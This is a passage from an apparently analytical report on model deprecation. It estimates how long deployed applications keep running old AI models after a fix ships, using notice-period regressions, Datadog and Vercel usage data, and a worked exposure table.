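A late share of 89% means odds of 0.89/0.11, or about 8.1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.22 gives about 1.8 to 1, or a late share of about 65%.

Among the 264 pooled commits for retirements with about 180 days' notice, about 81% were late, compared with 86% for the five Claude models with 60 to 76 days' notice. Only the Assistants API, with a year's notice, had a much lower late share. Its share was 14%, far below the roughly 41% the regression predicts for that much notice. The Assistants API was also unusual because it was a service for building applications, and leaving it meant rewriting code, which may have made developers plan ahead.

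The comparison between providers has a similar weakness. All the notices under 120 days in the table are Anthropic's and all the longer fixed ones are OpenAI's, so differences between their customers could explain part of the effect. Among Anthropic's retirements, the one with the longest notice had the highest late share. A year's notice may well help, but there is little evidence here that six months is much better than two.

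Even if the regression is right, longer notice has a cost when the old model has a known fault. Suppose late movers use the old model until its last day, and the others leave at an even rate during the notice period. With 60 days' notice and 89% late, the average use of the faulty model after the announcement is

0.89 × 60 + 0.11 × 30 ≈ 57 days.

With 180 days' notice and 65% late, it is nearly 150 days. Fewer products break, but their users are exposed to the fault for more than twice as long. Kim suggests ways to warn developers without lengthening the notice period. Providers could put a warning in every reply from a deprecated model, where it would reach the people running the application. Developers could also automatically check the model names in their code against the providers' retirement lists.

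### Two pictures of how customers use old models

Figures from companies that handle AI traffic conflict on how much of it stays on old models while those models are still available. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses data from more than a thousand customers of its monitoring service. GPT-4o was still the most common model in their requests in March 2026, nearly two years after its release. That month, 22% of the organisations used it and 19% used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached 17% in its first month.

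Vercel runs a gateway that connects applications to models from many providers. Its *AI Gateway production index* reports that Sonnet 4.6 took most of the Sonnet family's traffic by its first full month, although the older versions were still available. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), which covers June, reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.2 took 76% of its family's traffic for the month in about two weeks. Langfuse (2025), which sells tools for monitoring AI applications, estimated that models stayed in serious use for about six months.

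These findings are more compatible than they look because Datadog and Vercel measure use differently. Datadog counts an organisation as using a model even if it sends few requests, and more than 70% of its customers use at least three models. Vercel mostly measures tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, so the heaviest users dominate its figures. Suppose a company's chatbot processes a million tokens a day on Sonnet 4.5, and the company then launches a coding tool that processes nine million a day on Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.5's share of the company's traffic falls from 100% to 10%, although the chatbot still runs on it and the chatbot's users have none of the newer model's fixes.

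Both companies' customers are also unrepresentative. People who choose a gateway built for switching between models are likely to switch more often than others. Datadog acknowledges that its customers lean towards cloud services and take software performance seriously, and it picked the models for its comparison by hand. Still, it found that GPT-4o led in actual requests, which is hard to reconcile with nearly everyone moving within weeks. Most likely, much of the traffic moves quickly and a substantial minority stays for a long time.

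### Exposure for a hosted model

That pattern can be turned into a rough estimate of exposure, the average wait for protection once a fix is ready. The shares below are assumptions, since none of the usage data follows individual applications from one version to the next. Suppose a provider releases a model with corrected weights:

- 70% of use gets the correction after one day, through the provider's own app or through aliases.
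- 15% gets it after 30 days, when customers have tested the new version.
- 15% stays on the old version and leaves at an even rate over 18 months, or about 548 days. The average wait in this group is 274 days.

The exposure is

E = 0.70 × 1 + 0.15 × 30 + 0.15 × 274 = 0.7 + 4.5 + 41.1 ≈ 46 days.

Nearly nine-tenths of this comes from the last 15% of use.

The total wait is 226 days if training and testing the correction take 180 days, which is long compared with most recent model updates. The table shows how the total changes under different values of the other assumptions.

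| Covered after 1 day / after 30 days / later | How the last group leaves | Average wait once the fix is ready | With 180 days of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 15% / 15% | Evenly over 18 months | 46 days | 226 days |
| 90% / 5% / 5% | Evenly over 18 months | 16 days | 196 days |
| 50% / 20% / 30% | Evenly over 18 months | 89 days | 269 days |
| 70% / 15% / 15% | All at the end of 18 months | 87 days | 267 days |
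| 70% / 15% / 15% | Evenly over 6 months | 19 days | 199 days |

Kim's results suggest that most customers wait for the shutdown. If so, the fourth row is more realistic than the first, and the exposure nearly doubles. Retiring the old version after six months instead of 18 reduces the exposure by more than half.

If retraining takes 180 days, slow migration by customers accounts for only about a fifth of the total wait in the first row, so faster retraining would help more than faster migration. If retraining takes 30 days, migration accounts for about three-fifths. In either case, persuading a third of the last group to move within a month would cut the average wait by 12 days.
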